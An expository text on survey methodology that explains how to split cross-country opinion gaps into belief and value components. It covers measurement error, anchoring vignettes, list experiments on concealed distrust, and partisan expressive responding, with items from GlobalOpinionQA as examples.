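### Beliefs the survey missed

A belief that the survey didn't ask about stays in the remainder, where it is easily mistaken for a value. The belief share will therefore usually be too low, and a remainder is never proof of a difference in values.

This is usually but not always true, because some missing beliefs narrow the gap. Suppose people in B are more likely to expect officials to steal tax revenue, and that this lowers support there by five points. Equalizing beliefs about luck removes 10.5 points of the gap, but equalizing beliefs about theft adds five back. Together the two beliefs account for 5.5 points, or 22 percent of the gap instead of 42. For the same reason, the share can fall below 0 or rise above 100 percent. It exceeds 100 when values alone would have produced a gap in the opposite direction.

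### Noisy belief questions

Random error in the belief question pushes the belief share toward zero. Suppose one person in ten in each country misreads the question about luck and ticks the wrong box. The recorded difference in belief between A and B shrinks from 30 points to 24. The error also puts some believers in the non-believer group and some non-believers in the believer group, so the recorded difference in support between the groups shrinks from 40 points to about 32 in A and from 30 to about 22 in B. Since the belief part is the product of the two differences, the error reduces it twice. This error alone lowers the average belief share from 42 percent to 26.

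Ten percent is a plausible figure for a question that many respondents have never thought about. Asking about the same belief in two or three ways and combining the answers reduces the error, but an analyst using an old survey can do this only if the survey asked about the belief more than once. If the error is larger in one country, perhaps because of a poor translation, its effect on the share is harder to predict.

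### Beliefs that follow from values

The calculation assumes that values don't influence beliefs, but people sometimes believe what suits their values. In the extreme case, people decide on grounds of fairness that the government should redistribute income, and then conclude that the rich must have been lucky. The table for A and B could be the same as above, and the analyst would report a belief share of 42 percent, even though correcting people's beliefs about luck would change nobody's mind about redistribution. This problem generally makes the calculated share too high.

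A third factor, such as income, can have the same effect. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reports that richer people within a country are more meritocratic. If poorer people are also more likely to attribute success to luck, part of the difference in support between believers and others comes from their values, not from the belief itself. Making a separate table for each income group would reduce this bias.

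The swap is only arithmetic. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) discusses the conditions under which such a decomposition can be read as the effect of actually changing the explanatory variables. Old survey data rarely show that these conditions hold. Without an experiment, a belief share of 42 percent means that beliefs statistically account for 42 percent of the gap, and it would be a mistake to promise that supplying facts will close that part of the gap.

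### Habits of answering

Some people agree with almost anything an interviewer reads out, and they may be more common in one country than another. Suppose that in each of two countries, half of people believe in luck, half want redistribution, and the two opinions are unrelated. In the second country, though, a fifth of respondents agree with every statement, whatever their opinion. This raises both recorded support for redistribution and recorded belief in luck there to 60 percent, so the survey shows a ten-point gap in support even though opinions are the same. The belief share of that gap is zero using the first country's support rates and 17 percent using the second's. The average is about 8 percent, so the analyst would attribute 92 percent of the gap to the remainder and probably call it a difference in values.

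The direction of this bias depends on which questions the habit affects. If it affects only the attitude question and widens the gap, the added gap all goes into the remainder and the belief share comes out too low. If it affects both questions, it also creates a false link between belief and support, as it did here, and that pushes the share up. Questions that make respondents choose between two opposed statements are less vulnerable than agree-or-disagree questions.

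### Small groups and interval estimates

In some countries nearly everyone holds the belief, so few respondents are left to show how people without it answer. If 97 percent of 1,200 respondents hold it, the support rate among the others is based on 36 people, and a rate of 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 16 points either way. If the analyst gives this country the beliefs of one where opinion is evenly divided, those 36 people stand for half the population. They may also be unusual, since such a small minority is likely to include some people who weren't paying attention to the survey. Small groups make the belief share unreliable, though they don't bias it in a consistent direction. The analyst may have to merge answer categories or use only the other country's support rates.

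A resampling method called the *bootstrap* gives an idea of how reliable the share is. The analyst draws 1,200 respondents at random from A's 1,200, putting each one back before drawing the next. The analyst then does the same for B and recalculates the belief share from the new tables. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the shares form the interval. Each draw has to keep a respondent's belief and attitude together, so the bootstrap also requires microdata.

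For A and B, with 1,200 respondents each, the interval around the average share of 42 percent would run from about 34 to 50 percent, calculated here with a standard approximation that assumes simple random samples. The true uncertainty is greater because survey organizations usually interview people in clusters and weight their answers. Jann (2024) presents a command for the statistics program Stata that handles both bootstrap errors and complex survey designs.

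The interval also doesn't account for the choice of which country's support rates to use. It runs from about 39 to 57 percent with A's rates and from about 27 to 45 percent with B's. It reflects only sampling error, so a bigger sample would narrow it without removing any of the biases above. A survey of 100,000 people with a badly worded belief question would give a narrow interval around the wrong value.

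Percentages become useless when the gap is small. In samples of this size, the gap between A and B has a margin of error of nearly four points. If two countries were only three points apart, some of the resampled gaps would be close to zero, and the resulting shares would be hundreds of percent, positive or negative. In that case, it is better to report the belief part in points and omit the percentage.

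### Climate policy in 20 countries

The three percentages for each country were invented, but some real surveys include both kinds of question. In one of the largest, reported in *Fighting Climate Change*, Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2024) surveyed 40,680 people in 20 countries about three climate policies: a ban on cars with combustion engines, a green infrastructure program, and a carbon tax that returns the revenue to households in cash. The same respondents said how they thought each policy would affect emissions, poor households and their own households.

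Beliefs mattered a great deal. Personal characteristics such as age, income, politics and car use, together with the respondent's country, explained 17 percent of the variance in support for the three policies. With beliefs added, the figure was 70 percent. The table shows the four largest contributions and, for comparison, that of country:

| Belief or characteristic | Share of variance in support |
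|---|---|
| One's own household would lose from the policies | 14.5% |
| The policies would reduce emissions | 14.0% |
| The policies would reduce pollution | 10.1% |
| Low-income earners would lose | 8.3% |
| Country | 3.0% |

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues obtained these figures by adding the variables to the model in every possible order and averaging the results, much as one would average over orders of swaps. The full list includes trust in the government and worry about climate change, which are at least partly attitudes rather than beliefs. They sensibly left out the judgment that a policy is fair, since its correlation with support is 0.89. An analyst who counted that judgment as a belief could "explain" almost any gap.

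The 70 percent is a share of the variance among individuals, most of which lies within countries, so it should not be read as a belief share. In the example of A and B, the belief about luck explains only about 16 percent of the variance in support within A and 12 percent within B, but 42 percent of the gap between them. A belief can also explain more of the variance than of the gap. If only 40 percent of people in B believed in luck, as in A, the belief would still explain about 11 percent of the variance within B, but none of the gap.

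The figure for country is a better clue. Without beliefs in the model, adding the respondent's country raised the explained variance from 9 to 17 percent. With beliefs included, country contributes only 3 percent, averaged over different orders of adding the variables, including those where country is added before beliefs. This suggests that beliefs account for a good part of the differences between countries. It is only a hint, because the figure covers all 20 countries together and is measured in squared units.

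In the high-income countries, 37 percent of respondents supported the carbon tax, compared with 72 percent in China, India and Indonesia, a gap of 35 points. The share who thought their own household would gain was 20 percent in the first group and 57 percent in the second, a difference of 37 points. If support in both groups was 50 points higher among respondents who expected to gain than among those who didn't, this belief would account for roughly 0.37 × 50, or 18.5 points, a little over half the gap. If support was 25 points higher, it would account for about a quarter. The percentages alone aren't enough to tell which estimate is closer.

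Several of the threats are visible in this survey. About a third of respondents neither supported nor opposed a given policy, so a country where people prefer the middle option will appear less supportive. The samples in middle-income countries came from people online and included too many with college degrees, and weighting only partly corrected this. In eight countries, including France, India and Mexico, people who thought high earners would lose from a policy were *more* likely to support it. If one of these were compared with a country where that belief goes with opposition, the sign of the belief part would depend on the choice of country.

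The researchers also worried that respondents might adjust their stated beliefs to justify their views on policy. They tested this by paying 1,000 additional American respondents for correct answers, and the link between beliefs and support hardly changed. This is good evidence that people weren't knowingly giving false answers. It is weaker evidence against people sincerely believing what suits them, because payment doesn't change the answer of someone who already thinks it is correct. The survey's experiment is more persuasive. Respondents who watched a video on how the policies work, including their effects on emissions and on different income groups, became more supportive of them. A video on the damage from climate change did not have this effect. At least some of the association therefore exists because beliefs influence support.

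Dechezleprêtre and colleagues have deposited their data and code, so anyone could replace the assumed 50 points with the real support rates and calculate a belief share for any two of the 20 countries. Nobody seems to have published one for GlobalOpinionQA.

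## Handling questions about trust and institutional performance

Factual beliefs and value judgments are especially hard to separate in questions about confidence in institutions, and GlobalOpinionQA has many of them. Suppose that 80 percent of people in one country and 40 percent in another express confidence in their courts. The courts in the first country may be better. The courts in both countries may be equally good, but people in the second have heard about more scandals. People in both countries may know that one judge in fifty takes bribes but disagree about whether such courts deserve confidence. Or people in the first country may be afraid to criticize judges to an interviewer.

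Only the disagreement about what courts must be like to deserve confidence is a difference in values. The coding scheme therefore marks the item as a performance assessment rather than a belief or a value. To analyze the answers further, an analyst has to estimate separately what the courts do, what people know about them, what standard people apply and how willing they are to answer honestly. Political scientists have methods for estimating each of these, but all the methods are only partly effective.

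### Experience or upbringing

According to the *institutional* theory of trust, people trust institutions that perform well and stop trusting them when performance declines. According to the *cultural* theory, people learn early in life how much to trust others, and later extend that trust or distrust to institutions such as courts and parliaments.

If the institutional theory is right, better courts would close much of a gap in confidence. The gap could last a generation after the courts became equally good if the cultural theory is right, but even then it need not be a difference in values. Someone who learned as a child that officials cheat holds a factual belief, although it is hard to change.

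In *What Are the Origins of Political Trust?* (2001), Mishler and Rose tested the cultural and institutional theories against each other in post-communist societies. Adults there had grown up under one set of institutions and were now judging another, which makes it easier to separate the effects of upbringing from those of experience. The data combined national figures on economic and political performance with survey answers about upbringing, trust in other people and how well the country was doing. Mishler and Rose tested each theory at the level of countries and of individuals. The institutional theory, for example, predicts that countries with better records have more trusting citizens, and that individuals who think well of the record are more trusting than others in the same country. The results strongly supported the institutional theory, especially at the level of individuals, and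 gave little support to the cultural theory at either level.

The individual-level result is less decisive than it looks, because it links two opinions held by the same person. People may rate the government's performance highly because they already trust it, and a survey taken at one point in time can't show which opinion came first.

Van der Meer and Hakhverdian proposed a stricter test in *Political Trust as the Evaluation of Process and Performance* (2017), which uses data from the 2008 European Values Study in 42 countries. If trust is an evaluation, they argue, performance should affect trust more among people who care about that kind of performance and perceive it accurately. For example, corruption should reduce trust more among citizens who know about it and mind it. The effect depends on both a belief and a value, as in the expectancy-value model. A correlation between corruption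 and distrust is necessary for the theory but doesn't prove it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

To check whether people perceive an institution's performance accurately, a researcher needs a measure of that performance that doesn't come from the same people. Norris (2022), in *Trust in Government Redux*, separates *trust*, which is the public's judgment, from *trustworthiness*, which is whether an institution is in fact competent, honest and impartial. Norris calls trust in an untrustworthy government credulous and distrust of a trustworthy one cynical.

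She compared average trust in government, parliament, parties and the civil service with expert ratings of how well each country is governed. The survey data came from about 80 societies between 2017 and 2021. She classified the societies as open or closed by how much freedom of expression they allow. The table shows some of the correlations between trust and the ratings.

| Expert rating | 43 open societies | 35 closed societies |
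|---|---|---|
| Control of corruption | 0.58 | −0.01 |
| Government effectiveness | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Rule of law | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Liberal democracy | 0.37 | −0.64 |

Among open societies, control of corruption has a correlation of 0.58 with average trust, so it accounts for about a third of the variation. It accounts for none of the variation among closed societies, where people in the less democratic ones report more trust.

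The mismatch between trust and performance in closed societies more likely comes from what people know or are willing to say than from their wanting different things from a government. People who have lived through violence or economic collapse may prefer a strong leader, and Norris takes this explanation seriously, but her individual-level data suggest otherwise. In ten closed societies, including Vietnam, Iran and Ethiopia, respondents rated whether their parliament and government were competent, wanted to serve the country and were free of corruption. All three ratings predicted trust, competence most strongly, which suggests that people there want much the same from a government as people elsewhere. China was not among the ten, so this evidence doesn't cover the best-known case.

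The expert ratings are less neutral than Norris's term for them, "objective", suggests. An index of liberal democracy gives higher scores to countries with checks on the executive, and a respondent who judges the government by jobs and safety isn't making a factual error by disagreeing with the index. The line between open and closed countries is also rough, because Norris drew it at the average, which puts Mexico and Brazil in the closed group with China.

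Norris's findings on education are harder to accept. In 31 open societies with well-educated populations, trust correlated at 0.78 with an overall index of good governance, which she attributes to better-informed judgments. In nine less educated open societies, the correlation was −0.95. If people there merely knew too little to judge, it should be near zero. The strong negative correlation probably reflects something peculiar to those nine countries.

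Following the same countries over time would be more convincing, because a culture that changes slowly can't explain a sudden drop in trust. Kołczyńska (2020) notes in *The Economy and Governance as Determinants of Political Trust in Europe* that such tests are rare.

### Correcting for different standards

Two people can agree about what a government does and still choose different answers because what one calls "some" the other calls "a lot". *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) describes *anchoring vignettes*, which correct for this by having everyone rate the same fictional people.

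Their main example is political efficacy, meaning how much influence people think they have on government. It takes four steps:

1. The interviewer asks how much say the respondent has in getting the government to address issues that interest them. The five answers run from "no say at all" to "unlimited say".
2. The interviewer reads short stories about people who lack clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbors back an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and is likely to win. Jane thinks voting for the opposition is futile, because the government is certain to win. Moses can't vote, believes nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence. There are five such stories.
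3. The respondent answers the same question, with the same options, about each person.
4. The researcher replaces the respondent's own answer with its position among that respondent's ratings of the fictional people.

If $y$ is the answer about oneself and $z_1,\dots,z_J$ are the ratings of the $J$ fictional people, from least to most influential, the new score is

$$C=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y<z_1\\ 2 & \text{if } y=z_1\\ 3 & \text{if } z_1<y<z_2\\ \;\vdots & \\ 2J+1 & \text{if } y>z_J\end{cases}$$

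Suppose a Chinese respondent says he has "little say" and Moses has "some say", while a Mexican respondent says she and Moses both have "no say at all". The Chinese respondent's raw answer is higher, but he scores 1 because he places himself below Moses, while the Mexican respondent scores 2 because she places herself level with Moses.

Something like this happened when King and colleagues surveyed 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 people in three Mexican ones in 2002. Mexicans had recently voted out a long-ruling party in an election that observers widely called free and fair, and nothing comparable had happened in China. Yet the Chinese respondents reported more say in government than the Mexican respondents did. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents had rated themselves below the man who suffers in silence, and the correction reversed the order of the two countries.

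King and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that estimates where each group draws the line between one answer and the next. With this model, only a random part of the sample needs to hear the stories. Allowing for age, sex and education, the correction moved Chinese respondents from 0.67 standard deviations above Mexican respondents in political efficacy to 0.36 below. The line between "no say at all" and "little say" was more than one standard deviation lower in China than in Mexico.

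We can't check this against an independent measure of political efficacy, but we can for eyesight. In surveys in China and Slovakia, people gave similar ratings of their difficulty in recognizing someone across a road. Eye-chart tests showed that the Chinese respondents saw considerably worse. On average, they saw from 6 meters what a person with normal vision sees from 10.8 meters, compared with 8 meters for the Slovaks. After the researchers used vignettes to correct the self-ratings, the ratings also showed worse eyesight in China. This is good evidence that the method can work, at least for something as concrete as eyesight.

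### What the correction assumes

The correction depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that respondents apply the same standard to themselves as to the fictional people. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone understands each story the same way, apart from random error.

Both can fail. King and colleagues considered a health question about a person who can run 20 kilometers. In pretests, some people in sub-Saharan Africa saw the wish to cover such a distance on foot as a sign of oddness or even mental illness, so they rated this runner as less healthy than one who could manage only five kilometers. The team caught the problem through in-depth interviews.

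The political stories may have a similar weakness. Several involve opposition candidates or rival parties, which Mexican respondents know from experience but Chinese respondents have to imagine. King and colleagues found that the five fictional people came out in the expected order. This is reassuring but only a partial test, because if Chinese respondents credited all five with more influence than Mexican respondents did, the order would stay the same and the correction would still be wrong.

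Response consistency is especially doubtful when people rate their own government. A respondent who is afraid to criticize the courts at home can safely condemn a corrupt court in a story. She will then rate her own courts far above the fictional one, so the corrected score will overstate her confidence in them.

An analyst who doubts response consistency can still use vignettes to measure how differently countries use a scale, because this requires only that respondents understand the vignettes the same way. *Anchoring Vignettes as a Diagnostic Tool for Cross-National Incomparability of Survey Measures* takes this approach in nine European countries, using respondents' placements of hypothetical parties on a left-right scale to identify countries whose answers are hard to compare with the rest.

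How to interpret a difference in respondents' standards is also unclear. King and colleagues treat it as a fault in the measurement and remove it, while Zhou (2024), in *Do people in authoritarian countries have lower standards when evaluating their governments?*, treats it as a possible explanation for why authoritarian governments get good ratings. Vignettes alone can't show which interpretation is right, because a person who says the vignette character Moses has "little say" instead of "none" may expect less from governments or may use the words more loosely.

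Zhou asked about political trust and government responsiveness in China, Vietnam, Russia, Mexico and the United States, and found that people in authoritarian countries tended to apply lower standards. A second survey compared Beijing with Taipei, to hold culture and language roughly constant while the political system differed. Zhou concluded that fast economic growth was a more likely cause of the low standards than authoritarian rule. If so, the standards would presumably rise when growth slows, so they are unlikely to be a lasting national value, even though they are standards rather than beliefs.

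### Opinions that people conceal

Researchers use *list experiments* to find out how many people hide their distrust. In *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2022) surveyed 1,602 people in China online in 2018. One random group saw a list of four items (neighbors, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users and the police) and reported how many they trusted, without revealing which. Another group saw the same list with the central government added. If the first group trusts 2 items on average and the second trusts 2.77, then about 77 percent trust the central government.

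The actual estimate was 76.7 percent. When asked directly, 90.4 percent expressed trust, an overstatement of 13.7 points. Nicholson and Huang compare their results with three earlier estimates:

| List experiment in China | Survey method | Estimated overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Tang, central government | In person, national sample | 4 points |
| Nicholson and Huang, local government | Online | 5.3 points |
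| Nicholson and Huang, central government | Online | 13.7 points |
| Robinson and Tannenberg, central government | Online | 25 points |
| Li, Shi and Zhu, national leaders | Online | 28 points |

A working paper by Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, gave a range of 16 to 22 points. Differences in samples, dates and wording probably explain only some of the wide spread in the estimates for China. In the 2018 World Values Survey, 94.6 percent of Chinese respondents said they trusted the national government. Subtracting 4 points leaves about 91 percent and subtracting 28 leaves about 67, so even the largest estimate is compatible with majority trust.

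The overstatement also depends on the subject. Nicholson and Huang asked about the removal of the presidential term limit shortly after it happened. Among those who took a side when asked directly, 59.6 percent supported it, but estimated support was 22.6 points lower in the list experiment.

People also overstate trust for reasons other than fear. People who generally adjust their behavior to make a good impression overstated their trust in the central government more than others did. Nicholson and Huang take this as a sign that expressing trust is partly a social norm.

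One serious weakness of list experiments is that they are imprecise. They estimate the answer from the difference between two averages that also reflect how people feel about neighbors and the police. Nicholson and Huang's list estimate of trust in local government is 67 percent, with a confidence interval that reaches below 50. The margin of error is more than 17 points, so an overstatement of 5.3 points could easily be due to chance.

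The list format itself can also lower the estimate. In *Is Putin's popularity real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) estimated from list experiments in early 2015 that about 80 percent of Russians supported the president, within 10 points of the direct answers. The team ran further experiments between late 2020 and mid-2022, reported in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*. Taken at face value, these put his support 10 to 20 points below the polls. But the team also ran placebo experiments, which check whether the list format produces a gap even when people have no reason to lie, and found that the format was probably lowering the estimates. Without that check, a researcher might have attributed the whole gap to widespread fear, when part of it probably came from respondents miscounting.

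A list experiment can also underestimate how many people hide their distrust of the government. People who suspect the authorities of monitoring an online survey may not feel safe even when asked only how many items on a list they trust, and so may include the government in their count.

Refusal rates are another clue to how sensitive these questions are, though they don't detect people who answer and lie. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2021) reports that people in many authoritarian countries are no more likely than people in democracies to skip questions about the regime, which suggests that the questions may not be very sensitive there. China is an exception. An article in China Leadership Monitor estimates that roughly 10 percent of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing their attitudes toward the regime in surveys.

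Another drawback of using list experiments to calculate a belief share is that they give estimates only for groups. An analyst can subtract an overstatement from a country's total but can't correct each person's record before swapping beliefs.

### Who "most people" are

The World Values Survey also asks whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful in dealing with them. This question is mainly about a factual belief, how other people behave, although the answer may also depend on how much a respondent could bear to lose by being wrong. The phrase "most people" is ambiguous, since it can mean anyone from the neighbors to all of humanity. Researchers use the term *radius of trust* for how wide a group respondents have in mind.

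In *How General Is Trust in “Most People”?*, Delhey, Newton and Welzel estimated how wide a circle of people respondents in 51 countries have in mind when asked about trusting “most people”, and found that it is wider in some countries than in others. Kim and Kim reached a similar conclusion in *Defining and Measuring Generalized Trust*, using survey experiments in the Netherlands, France and Japan. Answers to the usual question about “most people” differed significantly from answers to one about strangers.

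Differences in the radius of trust, meaning how wide a circle respondents have in mind when they hear "most people," can reverse a ranking of countries. Suppose 60 percent of people in one country agree that most people can be trusted, but they are thinking of relatives and neighbors, and only 20 percent would trust a stranger. In another country, 40 percent agree, and they are thinking of strangers. The benchmark would rank the first country as more trusting, although its people are half as likely to trust a stranger.

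Vignettes don't solve this problem. King and colleagues designed them to correct for differences in how people use the answer options, and assumed that everyone understands the question in the same way. It is better to name the group, for example "people you meet for the first time". Researchers can also ask respondents whom they had in mind. In *Assessing the validity of generalized trust questions*, half the sample answered about "most people" and half about "people in your local area", and everyone then explained in their own words who had come to mind. An analyst who has only the original percentages should treat the item as country-relative, even though its wording mentions no country.

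### Working through a gap in confidence

For an item such as confidence in the courts, an analyst can combine these methods as follows.

1. Compare the answers with an outside measure of performance. Counts, such as the average number of months until a verdict, are better than expert ratings, because they contain less of the experts' own standards. The analyst estimates from many countries how confidence usually varies with the measure, and then predicts how large a gap the difference in performance would produce.
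2. Where the survey has vignettes, recalculate the gap as if people in both countries applied the same standard. Report this part separately, since it may reflect different expectations or only different uses of words.
3. Where list experiments exist, subtract the estimated overstatement. Use the whole range of estimates, because no single one is reliable.
4. Report the rest as unresolved. It can contain mistaken beliefs about the courts, attitudes learned in childhood and differences in values.

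If the survey also asked what respondents think the courts do, the analyst can swap those beliefs between the countries. This result should replace the prediction from the outside measure rather than be added to it, because the courts' performance affects people's confidence largely through their beliefs about it. The outside measure is still useful for checking whether those beliefs are accurate.

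Suppose countries A and B are both open societies, and 75 percent of people in A and 45 percent in B have confidence in their courts. If the difference in the courts' performance predicts 12 points of this 30-point gap and equalizing standards removes another 8, then 10 points remain unresolved. The order of the steps can change these figures, as it does when swapping beliefs.

If A were a closed society, the analyst would have no reliable link between performance and confidence there, so the 12 points would go back into the unresolved part, bringing it to 22. Based on the Chinese estimates, concealment could account for 4 to 28 points, leaving between 18 and −6. The analyst therefore couldn't tell which country's people had more confidence in their courts by the same standard.

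## When a factual answer expresses a value or an identity

Some people give survey answers they don't believe out of fear or politeness, and others do it to take sides. In April 2022, with a Democrat in the White House, a CBS News/YouGov poll found Democrats 41 points more likely than Republicans to call the national economy good, according to CNN's *How partisanship is making polling Americans more complicated* (2022). That gap is unsurprising on a question about how well the economy is doing. But Democrats were also 29 points more likely to say, correctly, that the number of jobs had risen over the past year. Either many Republicans didn't know about the job growth, or they knew and answered according to their view of the president.

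Political scientists call the second behavior *expressive responding*: giving a survey answer that is more partisan than what one actually perceives. If answers to factual questions partly express attitudes, an analyst who uses them to calculate a belief share is, in part, explaining one attitude with another.

### Paying for correct answers

One way to detect expressive answers is to pay respondents for correct ones. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) reports two experiments with nationally representative American samples, of 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Respondents answered five questions about economic facts, such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the price of gas. A randomly chosen group earned one dollar per correct answer in 2004 and two dollars in 2008. In 2008, another group was not paid but read an appeal to answer as accurately as they could.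 Time limits made it hard to look up answers.

The researchers sorted wrong answers by which party they favored. George W. Bush was president, so a Republican who understated unemployment made a *congenial* error and a Republican who overstated it made an *uncongenial* one. For Democrats, the labels were reversed. Among partisans who got neither money nor an appeal, 39.6 percent of answers were congenial errors and 28.1 percent were uncongenial, a bias of 11.5 points. Payment cut the bias to 6.1 points. In the 2008 study alone, the bias was 9.9 points without any incentive, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with the appeal, so the appeal worked about as well as payment.

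These estimates are imprecise. The overall reduction of 5.4 points has a standard error of 2.6, so the true figure could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about ten points. Prior and colleagues used one-sided tests, and neither of the 2008 reductions would be significant in the usual two-sided test. The differences by political knowledge are more informative. Without incentives, the people who knew most about politics gave the most biased answers, but with incentives they no longer did. They were presumably the ones who knew both the right answer and which answer helped their party.

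Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, paid people small amounts for correct answers and also for admitting that they didn't know. The payments sharply narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Rewarding "don't know" was clever, because someone with no idea whether inflation rose may otherwise pick the answer that suits their party. Americans turned out to know little about politics, but they were often aware of how little they knew. So when an analyst swaps such "beliefs" between two groups, some of them are guesses.

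### How much of the gap is insincere

*Partisan Expressive Responding* (Graham 2026), a later reanalysis of 44 American studies covering 242 questions, produced a smaller estimate. Treatments meant to discourage expressive answers reduced measured partisan bias by about a quarter on average, and paying for correct answers reduced it by about a third. The two parties' average answers were also strongly correlated across questions, at 0.81 before treatment and 0.86 after it, so partisans' factual beliefs overlapped considerably to begin with.

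Some of the quarter comes from honest guessing. Few people know the unemployment rate, so most work out an answer on the spot from whatever comes to mind, and party loyalty affects what comes to mind. Researchers call this *congenial inference*. A Republican under a Democratic president may think first of the president's failings and conclude that unemployment is high. With two dollars at stake, he may also remember that his sister found a job quickly and change his answer, even though his first answer was honest.

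Some people do misreport deliberately. In 2017, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. About 15 percent of Republicans picked Trump's, which was obviously smaller, compared with 4 percent of Democrats. Hardly any other survey question has an answer that plain, so the method can't be used for much else. Graham tested indirectly for both mechanisms. Each should produce more expressive answering among strong partisans and among the educated, but neither pattern appeared.

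In a 2025 experiment, Graham asked more than 2,800 American adults to predict economic statistics that the government had not yet released, so they could not look up the answers. Dolan (2025) describes the results in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*. Republicans, whose party had just regained the presidency, were 0.44 standard deviations more optimistic than Democrats. Among people offered $2 for a correct forecast, the gap was 0.38, which was not a statistically significant reduction, although they took longer and looked up more information. Graham concluded that the gap was mostly genuine, but that the experiment could have missed a small expressive effect.

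Other studies also suggest that survey respondents mostly believe the factual answers they give. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar found that partisans largely meant what they said about factual evidence, according to PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*. In their study, 855 participants let the researchers track their web browsing, and the slant of their everyday news reading matched that of the sources they chose in the experiment. Graham and Yair (2023) found that belief in the claim that Democrats stole the 2020 election held up unusually well under tests of sincerity. They add that a sincere respondent may still have doubts, which a yes-or-no answer conceals.

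*Expressive Survey Responding* (2022) argues that the evidence for insincere answers on divisive matters is limited and ambiguous, and offers another explanation for why payment changes answers. In its account, people have fairly stable political loyalties and use factual claims as interchangeable justifications for them. When making one claim would cost them money, they drop the claim and keep the loyalty. On this view, paid answers are no better than unpaid ones as a guide to what motivates people politically.

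If that is right, it undermines a belief share more than ordinary lying would, because equalizing beliefs that are only justifications would not change attitudes. But the claim probably doesn't hold in general. The video on climate policies in Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' survey raised support for the policies, which would be odd if beliefs never affected attitudes.

The American estimates also can't be applied directly to comparisons between countries, because they concern two parties arguing about one government. The nearest equivalent in GlobalOpinionQA may be a question such as whether control of oil was an important reason for the war on terrorism. A respondent in Pakistan or France could use their answer to express an opinion of the United States. It is unknown how many respondents do this, so assuming a quarter would be a guess.

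### Knowing the science and saying who one is

The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that some factual items mainly measure identity. In *Climate Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* (2015), he holds that people form beliefs about climate change both to learn what science has found and to be members in good standing of a community. The purpose that shapes an answer depends on how the researcher words the question.

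His evidence starts with a true-or-false item on the standard American test of scientific knowledge, which states that human beings developed from earlier species of animals. If the item measured knowledge of science, people who do well on the rest of the test should be more likely to get it right. This is true of less religious people, but a high score makes little difference among more religious people. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Constructing an “Ordinary climate science intelligence” assessment* explains that the gap between religious and nonreligious respondents disappears when researchers put "According to the theory of evolution" in front of the statement, so religious respondents evidently knew what the theory says.

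Kahan built a climate test on the same principle, beginning most items with "Climate scientists believe that". People from opposed cultural groups disagreed little about what scientists know but were divided over whether human activity is warming the planet.

This makes the bare items poor tests of scientific knowledge, but the answers may still be beliefs, because the added clause changes what the respondent has to judge. A creationist can sincerely answer "false" to the bare statement and "true" to the statement about the theory, much as an atheist can correctly explain the doctrine of the Trinity. She still believes her view of human origins, and it may well affect what she wants schools to teach.

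The creationist's answer therefore counts toward the belief share, but with a warning that telling her what biologists think would not change it, since she already knows. A survey with enough room should include both the plain question and the one about what biologists think. If a gap appears only on the plain question, reporting the scientific consensus is unlikely to close it.

### Three cases and their effect on the belief share

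An *insincere* answer usually makes the belief share too high, because the respondent picks the "belief" that fits the attitude. Beliefs about luck accounted for 42 percent of the gap in support for redistribution between the invented countries A and B. Suppose that a tenth of B's people want redistribution and don't think success is luck, but said it was to support their case. Correcting their answers lowers the proportion of believers in B from 70 to 60 percent. It also weakens the link between belief and support, since 88 percent of the remaining believers want redistribution, compared with 70 percent of everyone else. The belief share falls to 32 percent with A's support rates and 15 percent with B's, or 23 percent on average, so the insincere answers had nearly doubled it.

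Insincere answers can also hide a real difference in belief. If people in two countries claim out of national pride that their economy is booming, but only those in one country believe it, their answers will match, and any related difference in attitudes will look like a difference in values.

A *sincere belief shaped by values* is a real difference in belief, but supplying facts would close less of the gap than the share suggests. The same is true of beliefs about luck that people adopt to suit their idea of fairness. This category includes congenial inference, since the person really does draw the conclusion, and Kahan's creationist.

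Words such as "corrupt" and "fair" describe and judge at once, so the share can depend on whether the analyst treats the answer as a belief or a value, even when every respondent is honest and unbiased.

Better questionnaires can reduce the first problem. In *Less Partisan but No More Competent* (2025), Graham and Yair had 10,614 people in the United States and Israel sort statements into facts and opinions. Some of them first said whether they agreed with each statement or thought it accurate. Because they had already expressed their politics, they had less reason to do so while sorting, and the gaps between political camps shrank. Expressive answers had inflated the gaps by about 50 to 60 percent in the United States and 30 percent in Israel. But accuracy did not improve, because some people had been getting the right answer for partisan reasons. Partisan errors like those Mettler and Mondak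 found may therefore be partly a way of expressing political loyalty, but people still have real difficulty telling facts from opinions.

It also helps to ask people about their own circumstances. *Economic evaluations and partisan faultfinding* (2025), which uses daily Gallup polls, found that questions about society as a whole were the most prone to politicization and questions about personal finances less so. That is mildly reassuring about the climate survey, where the strongest predictor of support was whether people thought their own household would lose. But questions about a respondent's own finances cover only some of the beliefs an analyst needs.

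### Can a word like "corrupt" be split?

Some words both describe and evaluate, and changing the order of questions won't separate the two. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that for some words nobody can separate them. His main example is "cruel". A historian who calls a king exceptionally cruel is describing him, and may go on to explain a rebellion by his cruelty. The historian is also criticizing the king, without needing to add that cruelty is bad. Philosophers call such words *thick*, in contrast to thin words like "good" and "wrong", which convey little about what a thing is like.

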